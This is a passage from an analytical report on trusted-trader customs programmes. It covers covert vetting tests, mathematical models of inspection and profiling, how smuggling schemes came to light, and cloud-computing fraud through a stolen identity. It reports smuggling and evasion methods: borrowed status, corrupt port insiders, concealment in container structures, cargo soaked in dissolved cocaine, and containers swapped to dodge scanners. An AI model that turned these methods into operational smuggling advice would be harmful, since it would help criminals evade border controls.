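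GAO's tests also covered only the less strictly controlled part of the licensing system. They left out the on-site security review that applicants for the largest quantities face before they receive any material. NRC could reasonably reply that its examiners had saved their effort for the most dangerous cases. Trusted-trader programmes follow the same reasoning, which is why errors in their lighter checks matter so much.

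A more serious objection is that CTPAT applicants must have a history of moving international cargo, while applicants for an NRC licence could be new companies. A company invented a few months earlier would have no such history, so it would probably fare worse with CBP than it did with NRC.

The objection is strong for newly invented companies but much weaker for an established importer that smugglers have bought. That importer would have a genuine trading record, and a visitor would find real desks, staff and cargo. A site visit that could expose a nonexistent business is much less likely to reveal who secretly controls a real one. CBP also relies on documents and background checks until a specialist visits a new member. The NRC case of 2007 shows that an examiner can approve convincing documents without discovering that there is no company behind them.

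A covert application to CTPAT would be better evidence of whether a false company can pass the vetting than any comparison with radioactive materials, but no such test appears to be public. GAO's audits of the programme have relied on files and interviews. For its 2008 study, for example, GAO examined a sample of 25 company reviews CBP carried out in 2006 and spoke to officials, according to CBS News. Files can show whether staff followed the procedure, but if a false company had deceived the staff, its file would look normal.

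It is less clear whether anyone has tested admission to AEO or known-shipper status with a false application, since an authority may keep the results secret. In its AEO audit, the European Court of Auditors examined existing companies rather than submitting a false application.

Testing CTPAT properly would take longer than GAO's licensing tests. Investigators would have to import goods long enough to build up a history, or take over a small company that already had one. Taking over a company would be more useful, because it would test whether CBP notices a change of owner. It would also be expensive to repeat 30 times, so even a well-designed programme might show only that a false company can pass the vetting, without giving a reliable estimate of how often.

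## Formal models: when a trusted lane helps security and when it helps smugglers

GAO's tests prove that a false company can sometimes pass vetting, but they don't show whether a trusted lane makes smuggling easier overall. Officers who inspect certified companies less have more time to inspect everyone else, so a programme could let some smugglers through the trusted lane and still catch more in total. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out when that happens. Most of them studied airline passengers, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to cargo.

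### RAND's model of a trusted lane

In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2011), Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette modelled whether giving lighter screening to air passengers who pass a background check would still improve security if terrorists tried to exploit the scheme. RAND, the American research organisation where they worked, issued the paper before formal peer review, and a journal version followed in 2012.

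In the model, total screening effort is fixed, so any effort screeners save on trusted travellers goes to everyone else. The chance of detecting an attacker is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the effort spent on each traveller. This chance rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the first minute spent searching a bag raises it more than the tenth does.

Suppose screeners detect 60 per cent of attackers when they treat everyone alike. If half of all travellers become trusted and receive half as much screening, detection falls to 37 per cent in the trusted lane and rises to about 75 per cent in the public lane. Cutting trusted travellers' screening by 75 per cent instead would raise detection in the public lane to 80 per cent. If no attacker had trusted status, two in ten attackers would then get through, down from four in ten when everyone is screened alike.

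Jackson and colleagues considered three ways in which attackers might use the trusted lane, and a different remedy for each:

- Attackers apply for trusted status themselves. The remedy is a better background check.
- Attackers trick or force a genuine trusted traveller into carrying a weapon. A background check can't prevent this, so screeners must keep some screening in the trusted lane. The model sets the minimum at 25 per cent of the normal effort, a figure that the researchers call arbitrary.
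- A trusted traveller becomes a terrorist after the check. The remedy is to repeat the check, preferably at unpredictable times. The researchers thought that more than six months of trusted status without a new check would be a concern.

All three have counterparts in cargo: front companies, borrowed status, and employees whom smugglers recruit after a company has hired them. The law allows up to four years between CTPAT validations, which is much looser than RAND's suggestion for repeat checks. Companies may change more slowly than individuals, but a sale can put a new owner in charge in a day.

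### How many attackers the programme can tolerate

The table assumes a middling background check, which rejects 70 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of innocent applicants. Each figure is the lowest number of attackers that could get through with the programme, if the authorities choose the best possible cut in screening. Without the programme, 20 of every 100 attackers get through.

| Attackers who apply | 10% of travellers apply | 25% of travellers apply | 50% of travellers apply |
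|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 18.7 | 15.6 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 20.0 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| All | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.6 |

The programme works best when many travellers join and few attackers do. When half of all travellers apply and no attackers do, the programme more than halves the number of attackers who get through. When a quarter of travellers and all the attackers apply, any cut in screening makes security worse, so the best policy is to screen everyone alike.

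The bottom right cell is the most awkward for an authority. A small cut in screening would reduce the number of successful attackers from 20 to 19.6, but by the same formula the maximum cut would raise it to about 26. The authority would have to choose the cut without knowing how many attackers had applied. Jackson and colleagues therefore advised building a programme only where any plausible cut would improve on the starting point.

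Better vetting widens the range of safe choices. If a check rejects 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of innocent applicants, the figure in the bottom right cell falls from 19.6 to 13.3. But the researchers found little evidence on how accurate particular kinds of background check are, and in extreme cases the programme would need a check that catches more than 95 per cent of attackers. GAO's covert tests suggest that an authority should not assume its checks are that accurate.

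The model also somewhat overstates the security benefit of trusted lanes, because it assumes that attackers keep coming through the checkpoint even when the public lane becomes much stricter. Some would look for another way in, such as bribing airport staff. But the model leaves out a possible benefit of background checks. An attacker who fails the check in the model joins the public lane, whereas a real applicant might be arrested, and that risk could deter others.

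The differences between cargo and passengers matter more. A terrorist targeting passengers needs to succeed only once, while a cargo smuggler can lose some shipments and still make a profit. The model also accounts for coerced travellers only through the minimum level of screening and doesn't count them among the attackers who get through. Cargo criminals commonly use someone else's trusted status, so a model of cargo should count these cases.

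### A break-even calculation for cargo

A simpler calculation with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. Half of all cargo is trusted, and officers inspect 10 per cent of everything. They then cut the rate for trusted cargo to 2 per cent and use the time saved on the rest, where the rate rises to 18 per cent.

Let q be the probability that a smuggler's shipment travels under trusted status, whether through a front company, an insider or borrowed status. The chance that officers inspect the shipment is:

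0.02q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.18 − 0.16q

Officers inspect more than the original 10 per cent of smuggled shipments only if q, the share of those shipments with trusted status, is below one half. If q is a quarter, officers inspect 14 per cent of smuggled shipments and the programme helps security. If q is three-quarters, they inspect only 6 per cent and smugglers benefit.

Moving inspections from one group to another leaves the average rate for all cargo at 10 per cent. Smuggled shipments also face that average rate if they are divided between the groups in the same proportion as other cargo, so the break-even point equals the trusted share of cargo. The programme therefore helps security when smugglers are less likely than ordinary traders to have trusted status, and harms it when they are more likely. This holds for any trusted share of cargo and any cut in its inspection rate, as long as officers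 spend all the time they save inspecting other cargo and each extra inspection is equally useful.

If the authority keeps half the saving, for example by employing fewer inspectors, the inspection rate for other cargo rises only to 14 per cent. The chance of inspection becomes 0.14 − 0.12q, and the break-even point drops to one third. If the authority keeps the whole saving, other cargo gets no extra inspections, and any smuggler with trusted status makes the result worse. Smugglers can therefore exploit a trusted-trader programme much more easily if the authority promotes it as a way to save money than if it moves inspectors to other cargo.

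The second condition, that each extra inspection is equally useful, is often false. Officers who already open the most suspicious containers will spend any extra time on less suspicious ones. RAND's curve illustrates how much this matters. In its example with a 60 per cent detection rate and half of travellers trusted, halving the screening of trusted travellers puts the break-even point at about 39 per cent instead of 50. Cutting their screening by three-quarters lowers it to about 33 per cent.

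Smugglers can also change q. In the invented example, trusted status lowers the chance of inspection by 16 percentage points. A smuggler who would lose 1 million euros if officers opened the container should be willing to pay up to 160,000 euros per load for that status. If front companies or corrupt employees cost less than this, more smugglers will use them, and q will rise until finding more such companies or employees becomes too expensive or difficult.

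A smaller gap between the two rates reduces this incentive. With rates of 5 and 15 per cent, trusted status would be worth 100,000 euros per load, and the break-even point would still be one half. The authority would catch fewer smugglers in the public lane but give them less reason to leave it. Jackson and colleagues similarly argued that a deeper cut in screening for trusted passengers attracts more honest applicants but also more attackers.

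Seizure records are a poor guide to q because officers inspect trusted cargo less often. At the break-even point in the example, half of all smuggled shipments have trusted status, but only one in ten of the smuggled shipments that officers catch would have it. The small share of recorded incidents involving CTPAT members therefore does not show whether the programme helps or hinders smugglers.

### Smugglers who ship repeatedly

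The calculation so far gives the chance of catching a single shipment. When a front company sends cocaine every month, the authority also wants to know how many loads will get through before officers open one.

At an inspection rate of 10 per cent, officers open one of the company's containers every 10 shipments on average. In the trusted lane, at 2 per cent, this takes 50 shipments, and outside it, at 18 per cent, between 5 and 6. If the authority wants to minimise the average wait before an inspection, the break-even point falls from one half to one tenth, because 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5.56 is about 10. A programme that catches more smuggled shipments can therefore still allow a few certified smugglers to operate for a long time.

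Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, used a similar measure to ask how authorities should divide their inspections when some people are more likely to be dangerous than others. He assumed that there is exactly one wrongdoer, that the authority knows each person's risk accurately, and that it keeps picking people at random until it finds the wrongdoer. It keeps no record of whom it has cleared, so it may check the same innocent person many times.

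To apply the model to companies, let pᵢ be the probability that company i is the smuggler and fᵢ the share of inspections it receives. If company i is the smuggler, officers need 1/fᵢ inspections on average to find it. Averaging over all the companies, weighted by pᵢ, gives the sum of pᵢ/fᵢ, and the best policy minimizes this sum.

If there are 100 companies and officers inspect them equally, the search takes 100 inspections on average. Inspecting in proportion to risk also takes 100 on average, because setting fᵢ equal to pᵢ makes each of the 100 terms in the sum equal to 1. Officers find a smuggler sooner if it is a high-risk company but take much longer if it is a low-risk one, and the two effects cancel exactly.

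Press showed that the best inspection rate is proportional to the square root of risk. If a trusted company is one hundredth as likely to be the smuggler as another company, it should receive one tenth as many inspections, not one hundredth. With 50 companies of each kind, finding the smuggler then takes an average of about 60 inspections instead of 100. If officers could inspect 10 per cent of all cargo and each group shipped the same amount, the rule would give rates of about 1.8 per cent for trusted companies and 18.2 per cent for the others, very close to those in the invented example.

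*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) sets out the proof and its assumptions more carefully, and separates how often an item comes before an inspector from how often the inspector then checks it. This distinction matters for cargo because a company that ships ten times as often gives officers ten times as many chances to inspect it. If two companies are equally likely to be the smuggler, the rule gives them the same number of inspections, so the busier company's inspection rate per container is one tenth of the other's. This alone could justify some of the lighter treatment that large importers receive, even if vetting revealed nothing about them.

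When inspections can miss contraband, the best inspection rate depends on the square root of the risk divided by the chance that an inspection finds it. For the same level of risk, a company whose cargo is harder to search should therefore be inspected more often.

The most serious criticism is that Press minimised the wrong quantity, the average time to detection. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argued that airports should minimise the chance of escape, because a terrorist carrying a bomb has to be stopped on the first attempt. For a single attempt, the best policy is to check the people with the highest risk. In Meng's example, officers can check 220 of 880 people. The terrorist escapes 75 per cent of the time if officers choose at random, about 34 per cent under the square-root rule, and 15 per cent if they check the 220 riskiest people.

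Meng is right about suicide bombers, but smugglers fall between Meng's case and Press's. A gang that hides drugs once in a stranger's container resembles Meng's terrorist, while a front company that ships every month is closer to Press's case. Meng also found that as the number of attempts grows, the policy that minimises escape moves closer to inspecting everyone equally. Repeated smuggling is therefore a reason to keep inspecting low-risk companies under either measure.

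Press also assumes that inspectors keep no record of earlier inspections. Customs authorities do keep records, but a clean container in March is weak evidence of what the same company will ship in June, so officers still have good reason to inspect it again. The assumption that the authority knows the risks accurately is harder to accept, because nobody has shown that a certified company is one hundredth as risky as an uncertified one, or one tenth. Setting inspection rates by the square root of risk reduces the effect of such errors. If the true ratio were one twenty-fifth instead of one hundredth, the right inspection rate for certified companies would double, whereas it would rise fourfold if inspections were proportional to risk.

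### How adversaries learn who gets less scrutiny

Press treated each person's risk as fixed, but an organised group can look for members whom the authorities consider safe. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) made this argument about the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, which American airports then used to select passengers for closer searches. The system's criteria were secret, but passengers could tell whether officers had singled them out. A group could therefore send members on harmless trips, see who attracted no attention, and choose one of them for the attack.

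In their example, 8 per cent of passengers get a closer search, which catches an attacker 75 per cent of the time. The ordinary check catches an attacker 25 per cent of the time. If officers choose the 8 per cent at random, they stop 29 per cent of attackers. If they instead choose 6 per cent by profile and only 2 per cent at random, a group can send a member the profile does not flag. That member can get a closer search only through random selection, so officers stop 26 per cent of such attackers.

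Chakrabarti and Strauss also ran computer simulations with profiles of varying accuracy. In all of them, profiling did worse than random selection once the group required a few trips without a closer search before attacking. The detection rates in the example were arbitrary, and the difference between 29 and 26 per cent is small. The argument is still persuasive, because an accurate profile doesn't help much against a group that can find the exceptions.

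That logic holds only if the group has enough varied members, each member's rating stays the same between trips, and the authorities fail to link the members to one another. Martonosi and Barnett (2006) questioned these assumptions in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* and added that a bad result on a trial trip might deter an attacker.

In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60 per cent chance of being rated high-risk. He would succeed 15 per cent of the time under the closer search and 80 per cent under the ordinary one, and he won't attack if his chance is below 25 per cent. Without a trial trip, he estimates his chance at 41 per cent and goes ahead. If he makes a trial trip and officers single him out, he gives up, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32 per cent.

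This result depends on there being only one terrorist. With the same numbers, if the system rated two members of a group independently, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was rated low-risk. The group's overall chance of success after trial trips would be about 51 per cent, which is higher than without them. Deterrence also matters less in smuggling, where a group can treat a lost load as a business cost.

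Smugglers have some advantages over the terrorists in these models. A company learns from its ordinary trade how often officers inspect its cargo, and that trade also pays for the trial shipments. A CTPAT member also knows that it has certified status, which it may keep for years, so the assumption of a stable rating fits trusted-trader programmes well. The hacker Davy de Valk didn't need trial shipments, because he could look up other companies' scanning histories.

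But a trafficking group can't produce unlimited companies with long trading records. Customs can also look for shared owners, addresses or drivers, which would make it harder to use one company after another. The probing argument is therefore stronger for borrowed status, where smugglers can choose among thousands of genuine companies, than for front companies, which they have to build or buy.

Both pairs of researchers concluded that improving the basic check for everyone can do more than improving the profile. In the *Carnival Booth* example, raising the basic check's detection rate from 25 to 40 per cent increases the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29 to almost 43 per cent. Martonosi and Barnett pointed out that everyone passes through the basic check, including attackers the profile misses. Improving the profile may still be more cost-effective in some cases. Weighing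 is one such basic check for cargo, and a weight mismatch exposed the cocaine in de Valk's Costa Rican container.

### Why some inspections should be random

These models differ on how much inspectors should concentrate on high-risk cargo, but they support keeping some random inspections of trusted companies. As at Rotterdam, a smuggler who learns what officers consider suspicious still can't predict the random checks, though he may bribe whoever carries them out.

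Random inspections also protect against borrowed status, which vetting can't detect. Jackson and colleagues suggested varying the amount of screening unpredictably, which might allow a lower minimum level of screening because attackers could not count on a day when it was light. The same should apply to the residual inspection rate for certified companies, which might average 2 per cent but be 1 per cent in one month and 4 per cent in another.

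Random inspections also let an authority compare how often trusted containers and others carry contraband, which seizure records can't show. Suppose officers randomly inspect 20,000 containers from each group and find contraband in 5 of the trusted ones and 15 of the others. If both groups ship the same number of containers, about a quarter of smuggled loads have trusted status. That share is an estimate of q, which the authority could compare with the break-even point.

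Border officials already use this approach for passengers who carry prohibited plants, food or animal products. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) reports that the responsible department regularly carried out extra inspections after normal screening to see what its officers had missed. In one survey, officers choosing passengers by their own judgement were about 1.3 times as efficient as random selection. The department could not have measured this modest advantage from the officers' successes alone.

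Measuring drug smuggling would be harder because contraband in cargo is probably much rarer. If one in 10,000 trusted containers held drugs, 20,000 random inspections would find two on average, with a 14 per cent chance of finding none. An authority might have to combine several years of results to tell whether certified companies were safer. It would also have to prevent officers from replacing a randomly chosen container with one they thought more suspicious.

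## How the abuse came to light

Random inspections are the best way to measure how much smuggling goes undetected, but none of the schemes described so far is known to have been found through one. Detectives following people, troopers at the roadside and border officers doing routine checks discovered most of them. In the table, "alleged" marks cases that rest on charges or accusations.

| Case | Route of abuse | What first exposed it | Programme or outside |
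|---|---|---|---|
| Tijuana truck, 2009 | Unclear, possibly the driver | A dog at the border | Outside: border officers |
| Air carrier in GAO's sample | Not established | Seizures by CBP officers | Outside: CTPAT staff matched the name later |
| MSC Gayane, 2019 | Insiders using other companies' cargo | A long investigation of MSC crews | Outside: criminal investigators |
| Chicago flight attendant (alleged) | Insider | Probably an existing case against the traffickers | Outside: criminal investigators |
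| San Diego baggage handlers (alleged) | Insiders | First lead unclear | Outside: criminal investigators |
| Dallas airport workers (alleged) | Insiders | Probably an undercover operation | Outside: criminal investigators |
| Tucson parcel workers (alleged) | Insiders, perhaps with borrowed status | First lead unclear; undercover parcels followed | Outside: criminal investigators |
| San Ysidro border officer | Corrupt official | First lead unclear | No programme involved |
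| Rotterdam customs officer (alleged) | Corrupt official | First lead unclear | Unclear |
| San Antonio truck, 2022 | Borrowed status | The deaths of the migrants | No programme involved |
| Copied Lowe's truck, 2024 | Borrowed status | A trooper's questions | No programme involved |
| Stolen truck, Webb County (alleged) | Borrowed status | First lead unclear | No programme involved |
| Cloned truck, Webb County, 2026 | Borrowed status | A roadside stop | Outside: state trooper |
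| Stolen container codes, from 2018 | Insiders and hackers | Missing and misplaced containers | Outside: port authorities |
| Davy de Valk's plant container, 2020 | Borrowed status | A weight mismatch; messages later exposed de Valk | Outside: police |
| Los Angeles seal-swapping (alleged) | Owners and staff of logistics firms | A routine agricultural examination | Outside: CBP specialists |

CTPAT staff did not make the first discovery in any of these cases. Many had nothing to do with the programme, so it could not have exposed them. But in the four with some link to CTPAT (the Tijuana truck, the air carrier, the Gayane and the cloned truck), someone else still found the contraband or migrants first.

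The table may understate how much abuse trusted-trader programmes find. If a certified company catches a dishonest dispatcher, tells CBP and tightens its procedures, there may be no trial or press release.

### Inspections, scanners and dogs

A random inspection can catch a smuggler whom nobody suspects, but only if the officer can find the drugs in the container. The World Customs Organization's *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains* (2025) analysed more than 2,600 drug seizures from 2023 and 2024. In 767 of them, smugglers had used the rip-off method, with an average load of about 490 kilograms. In another 752, they had hidden the drugs in the structure of the container itself, and the average load was only about 88 kilograms. An officer who opens the doors and checks the boxes could easily miss a load like that.

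Traffickers get past scanners in different ways. Colombian traffickers increasingly soak legitimate cargo in dissolved cocaine, which X-rays do not reveal, so officers depend more on dogs, according to the marine insurer Gard. Groups in Ecuador still hide cocaine in banana crates and frozen fruit pulp, where a scanner could show it, because they know the ports don't have enough people to look at every image.

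Scanners and dogs only help if the suspect container reaches them. In June 2020, the driver of a straddle carrier, a vehicle that lifts and moves containers, swapped a container from Ecuador for another at the port of Antwerp so that the original would avoid the scanner. Somebody also switched the container number stickers, and a security officer turned the cameras away, according to The Brussels Times' *Security officer goes from acquittal to four years in prison*. Two days later, the authorities found 455 kilograms of cocaine in the container's floor.

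Better equipment may also increase the demand for insiders. Bisschop, Roks and Staring found that more physical security at Rotterdam moved trafficking to other places in and around the port and made insiders increasingly indispensable. An authority that buys more scanners therefore also needs ways to find out who is helping smugglers avoid them.

### Informers and undercover operations

Investigators who start with people can identify a corrupt employee before they find any drugs. In September 2025 a task force investigating employees inside Sydney's ports seized about 500 kilograms of cocaine, according to *Criminal currents*, a publication of Australia's criminal intelligence commission (ACIC). Informants also helped American agents focus on MSC's crews.

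An informer can report only what he knows, and may exaggerate in return for money or a shorter sentence. A small group whose members all keep quiet may never attract attention. Undercover operations avoid some of these problems because officers see what a suspect agrees to do. But they show a suspect's willingness to smuggle rather than his past conduct. The Dallas defendants allegedly carried fake drugs, which is little evidence of how much real contraband they or their colleagues had carried before.

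### What decrypted messages revealed

The encrypted Sky ECC messages that exposed de Valk were part of a much larger collection. According to Computer Weekly, French, Dutch and Belgian police broke into the service's network in 2020 and gained access to messages as users exchanged them. *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation* (Oerlemans and Royer, 2023) reports that the operation collected about 1 billion messages from 70,000 phones.

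From February 2021, officers used the messages to find dozens of batches of drugs in Antwerp, including nearly 11 tons of cocaine in one container, according to OCCRP's *Belgian Police Seize 27 Tons of Coke After Cracking Encrypted Phones* (2021). A court confirmed the arrests of four suspected intermediaries, including a port company employee. Prosecutors said the suspects had exploited their access to official databases such as the national register.

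The Brussels Times reported in *Ten Antwerp port workers arrested in cocaine investigation* that police in a later operation arrested ten people in important positions at the port. Suspects in other Sky ECC cases included shipping company staff, office workers, customs officers and owners of port warehouses. The warehouse owners are notable because ordinary port investigations tend to stop at the young men who collect the drugs. Arrests and suspicions don't prove guilt, but these suggest that smugglers had helpers well beyond the quayside.

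An Antwerp court convicted the straddle-carrier driver and an accomplice but acquitted the security officer for lack of proof. On appeal, prosecutors produced Sky ECC messages in which the officer agreed to help with the swap, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison. The messages were the only proof of his involvement, because the seizure showed that someone had moved the container but not who had helped.

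In the second case, a message to a drug trafficker read "I stayed away from your container", and investigators attributed it to a 60-year-old customs officer. A court sentenced him to five years in December 2023. The appeal court acquitted him at the prosecution's request because nobody had proved that he was using the phone, according to The Brussels Times' *Customs officer convicted of importing drugs and passive corruption acquitted on appeal*. A message can therefore be good evidence that an insider existed without reliably identifying that person. Defence lawyers in another Antwerp trial have challenged the reliability of the Sky ECC files themselves.

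Messages from EncroChat, a similar service that police broke into in 2020, exposed at least ten suspected leaks by Dutch police officers, according to Dutch News' *EncroChat messages reveal at least ten cases of ‘bent coppers’ leaking info* (2020). These cases are not direct evidence about port workers, but a police chief warned that criminals also look for people in companies who have access to information.

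Messages reveal schemes regardless of how often officers inspect the cargo, which makes them especially useful for studying trusted companies. But they cover only people who used the service while police could read it. A warehouse worker whom a gang threatened in person may not appear in them.

Police also have to choose which messages to follow up. In January 2023 the head of Belgium's federal judicial police said investigators had used only "a relatively small proportion" of the Sky ECC evidence, although they had opened 511 case files, according to Taipei Times (2023). Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Sixth Monitor of Organised Crime* warns of blind spots in this kind of policing, because enforcement choices partly determine the picture of crime that emerges.

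### What data analysis can find

CTPAT's daily search of the seizure database is a simple form of data analysis, but it cannot discover smuggling that officers have missed.

Risk-scoring software relies mostly on what companies declare, so it works poorly when smugglers exploit another company's trusted status. When they hide cocaine in a genuine fruit importer's container, the importer's declaration still describes its own goods truthfully. The World Customs Organization therefore recommends that customs agencies look beyond import declarations when they choose what to inspect.

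Physical records, such as the mismatched weight in de Valk's case or the temperature records from the MSC Carlotta, can be more revealing. In February 2023 the Dutch and Belgian governments and five shipping companies, including MSC, agreed to work on containers that trigger an alarm when someone tampers with them, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands and Belgium enlist shipping companies in fight against drug smuggling*. They also agreed to exchange more information to help customs target its checks better.

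Such systems fail if an insider enters false data or if smugglers change their habits. The average cocaine load seized from containers in Belgium, or in South America on the way to Belgium, fell from 776 kilograms in 2023 to 467 in 2024. A weight check that would detect a tonne of cocaine might miss 50 kilograms in a refrigeration unit.

### Reports by the companies themselves

Employees know what normal business looks like and may notice a problem before a customs officer could. EU law already requires AEO companies to instruct staff to tell customs about compliance difficulties. The companies must also promptly report anything that might affect their authorisation, which can include a break-in, a cyberattack or misconduct by an employee.

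The European Commission's *AEO* (2026), guidance published on 31 March, asks companies to go further and pass on suspicions voluntarily. Its examples include:

- a broken seal, or an open container in an unusual place;
- a new customer who knows almost nothing about the product it wants to import;
- an employee who is suddenly much richer, or who turns up outside working hours;
- someone offering staff a chance to "earn some money".

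The company should say what it saw, when and where, and identify the people and vehicles involved if it can. The Commission recommends that each national authority name a single contact point. It also favours anonymous reporting, because the person who receives an internal report might be working for the smugglers. National authorities are then supposed to share relevant information through the EU's customs risk management system.

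The guidance is not binding, and several countries already had their own schemes. Belgium's PortWatch website takes anonymous reports from port workers, fishermen and others. Swedish customs gave 142 presentations to about 2,500 business contacts in 2025 and signed 13 new cooperation agreements. Those figures measure effort, and the guidance doesn't include the number of suspicions AEO companies reported or seizures that followed, so there is no way yet to judge how well the approach works.

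### Whether the threat of losing status encourages silence

An honest company has some reason to report a problem early. AEO law requires it to, so a company that stays silent commits a second breach. Losing status can also do a company enough harm to change its behaviour. MSC invested heavily in security after the Gayane seizure, although enormous penalties and bad publicity also gave it reason to. Spending on cameras also doesn't show that a company would tell customs about a suspect employee.

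There is more evidence that companies keep quiet about abuse. CTPAT's acting director believed that members seldom report incidents, and some Rotterdam employers dismissed workers they suspected without warning other firms. The Commission seems to think fear also discourages reporting, since it urges customs authorities to let companies refer suspicions without fear of punishment or unnecessary delays to their cargo.

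An example with invented figures shows why a company can be tempted to hide an incident. Suppose an authority suspends one third of the companies that report an incident and every company it catches hiding one, but discovers only 5 per cent of hidden incidents. A company then faces a 33 per cent risk of suspension if it reports and a 5 per cent risk if it stays silent. If it cared only about its status, it would report only if the risk after reporting fell below 5 per cent. Certified status makes silence more tempting, because lighter inspection lowers the chance that anyone else will find the problem.

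A manager who finds cocaine and hides it may go to prison, so the incentive to stay silent applies more to an odd seal or a suspect employee than to an actual find. Low numbers of reports could also mean that companies rarely notice anything. The evidence is thin, but it leans towards companies noticing problems and not reporting them. If CBP collects members' reports centrally, as it now plans to, it could at least check whether companies report more often when it treats those that come forward more leniently.

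### How many loads one discovery stands for

Suppose officers inspect 8 per cent of ordinary containers and 2 per cent of trusted ones, and always find any drugs in the containers they inspect. If smugglers send 1,000 loads through each group, officers find 80 in ordinary cargo and 20 in trusted cargo. Seizure records would make trusted cargo look four times safer, even though smugglers used both equally.

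The correction is simple if inspection is the only means of discovery. Each load found in ordinary cargo represents 12.5 loads (1 ÷ 0.08), and each load found in trusted cargo represents 50 (1 ÷ 0.02), four times as many.

Now suppose that informers or decrypted messages also expose 10 per cent of the loads in both groups, regardless of inspection. The chance of discovery is then one minus the chance that a load escapes both inspection and a tip-off:

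- Ordinary cargo: 1 − (0.92 × 0.90) = 17.2 per cent
- Trusted cargo: 1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8 per cent

A discovery in trusted cargo now represents only about 1.5 times as many loads as one in ordinary cargo. If investigators concentrate on a trusted company, as they did on MSC in 2019, and tip-offs expose 30 per cent of the loads in trusted cargo, the multiplier falls to about 0.5. If tip-offs expose none of the loads in trusted cargo but still expose 10 per cent of those in ordinary cargo, it rises to 8.6. The inspection rates are the same in all of these examples, so knowing them is not enough to correct the seizure figures.

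Tip-offs account for too many real seizures to ignore. Dutch police attributed the seizure of 170 tonnes of cocaine to messages from seven encrypted services, according to Dutch News' *Dutch police have over one billion chat messages sent by crooks* (2023). Which shipments were seized therefore depended partly on which phones the traffickers bought. *Europe and the global cocaine trade* (2022), by the EU's drugs and police agencies, EMCDDA and Europol, similarly advises caution with seizure data because police strategies, resources and priorities affect them.

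It can be hard to tell from seizures even whether trafficking is rising or falling. In Belgium the weight of cocaine found in containers fell from 115 tonnes in 2023 to 59 tonnes in 2024, while the number of detections rose from 120 to 145. The *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), from the organised-crime research group GI-TOC, interprets a similar pattern at Antwerp as a move to smaller loads rather than a fall in trafficking. WCO found that neither the price nor the availability of cocaine in Europe changed in 2024, which supports that reading.

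The same problem affects estimates of which route smugglers use most. WCO's *Unprecedented scale of criminal infiltration of global cargo supply chains* reports that insiders played some part in 68 per cent of the detections analysed, but that these accounted for only 41 per cent of the drugs by weight. The analysts sometimes inferred an insider's role from the smuggling method. The other detections mostly involved small boats or drugs hidden in cargo in more traditional ways, and their average load was about three times as large as in the insider cases. A front company that packs cocaine among its own goods needs no stolen code or corrupt crane driver, so fewer people can expose it. Front companies may therefore account for a much smaller share of discoveries than of smuggling.

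Only random samples of trusted and ordinary containers avoid these difficulties, because the authority sets the chance of inspection and tip-offs don't change it. Estimates of cocaine production or consumption can't replace such samples, because they don't show whose containers carried the drugs.

The sampling would still need care. If a thorough search finds only 80 per cent of hidden loads, the authority should raise its estimate by a quarter. Containers already under suspicion must stay in the draw, or the sample will leave out loads that investigators know about. Officers also have to secure each chosen container before anyone at the port can swap it, as the driver in Antwerp did. The sample would show how often certified companies' cargo contains contraband, but investigators would still have to find out who put it there.

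## Documented attempts to gain computing, chips or AI services through false or borrowed standing

Computing suppliers have also faced false companies, stolen identities and dishonest insiders. Two men obtained millions of dollars' worth of cloud computing, one under a stolen name and the other with an invented business. American prosecutors have charged people with sending restricted AI servers to China through intermediaries. The AI company Anthropic says competitors used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models.

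Few of these suppliers are known to have run anything like CTPAT. But they all had to decide how far to trust a customer, and in both cloud cases the provider gave extra computing to a customer who had lied about who he was or what he was doing.

### Cloud computing in a games executive's name

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, forged American driving licences for users of a dark-web forum. In return he received the names, addresses and card details of 70 people, including Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's credit card account and used his details to register with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet, according to The Star (2022).

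Ho wanted the computers to mine cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by competing to verify transactions, which takes a great deal of computing power. Between November 2017 and January 2018, he obtained about $5.2 million worth of computing power from AWS in Merrill's name. He got about $250,000 worth more from Google.

American prosecutors alleged that Ho used false email accounts and persuasion to get higher account privileges, more processing power and storage, and deferred billing. These let him use far more computing before he had to pay. He was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by data usage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*.

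According to the indictment, as O'Gara (2019) quotes it, he gained access to premium services partly through his apparent connection with his victim's company, "a legitimate and sizable AWS customer". He used borrowed status, as the cloned trucks in Texas did. AWS was dealing with someone other than the games company, which it may have had good reason to trust.

Ho also tried the same scheme on AWS with another man's details and got only $21 worth of computing. This suggests that Merrill's name and company helped him a lot, but it is only one comparison. Ho may have dropped the second account early, or AWS may have become more careful.

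AWS kept supplying Ho after he failed to pay a $1.8 million bill, about a third of everything he took from the company. AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails to "Merrill" brought no payment, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024). The real Merrill's financial staff had already paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, but he later got the money back.

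When AWS emailed the customer, it was asking the impostor to vouch for himself. A phone call to someone it already knew at the games company would probably have exposed him much sooner. As with a cloned truck, the remedy is to check with the real company through a channel the impostor doesn't control.

Police in Singapore arrested Ho in September 2019 after tracing one of his user names to his social media accounts. He pleaded guilty to 12 charges, including a drug offence, and in June 2022 a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison. Although the conviction did not come from the American indictment, the Singapore case confirmed the indictment's central claim that he had obtained the computing with stolen identities.

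### A training company with no students

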